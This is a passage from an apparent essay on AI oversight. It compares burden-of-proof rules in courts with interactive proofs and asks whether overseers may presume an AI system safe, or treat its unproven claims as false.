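Courts also have to satisfy people other than the judge. Linna and Linna list impartiality, predictability and openness among the requirements of a legitimate legal system, and say that the parties and the public must be able to scrutinise each step of a decision. An interactive proof can be sound without meeting these requirements. In the graph protocol, the verifier has good reason to be convinced, but a record of the conversation proves nothing to someone who doesn't trust the verifier, so a judge who could offer the public only such a record would not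 have justified the verdict.

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that normally everyone in a disagreement has to give reasons for what they claim. People often assume that one side has to prove its case and the other wins by default, but the paper treats this as the exception. It argues that law and formal debate can put the burden on one side because their discussions do not aim at the truth. Overseers of AI systems mostly do want the truth, so if the paper is right, they cannot justify a one-sided rule just by pointing out that courts have one. We presume that a defendant is innocent largely because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and that gives us no reason to presume that a program is safe until somebody finds a fault in it.

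The one-sided rule in an interactive proof has a different justification: the verifier cannot recognise true claims without the prover's help. The rule also governs only what the verifier accepts, so an overseer who rejects a claim of safety can keep looking for evidence on both sides. The criticism does apply to an overseer who follows *In re B* and treats whatever an AI system failed to prove as false, or who treats an unproven danger as nonexistent.
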